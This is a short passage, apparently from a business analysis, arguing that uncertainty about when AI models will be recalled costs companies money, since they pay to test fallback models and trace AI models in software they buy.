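Uncertainty about recalls costs money even when no model is recalled. Companies that follow Forrester's advice now pay to test fallback models and to trace every AI model inside the software they buy. They would need to do less of this if they knew what would trigger the next recall and how much warning they would get.
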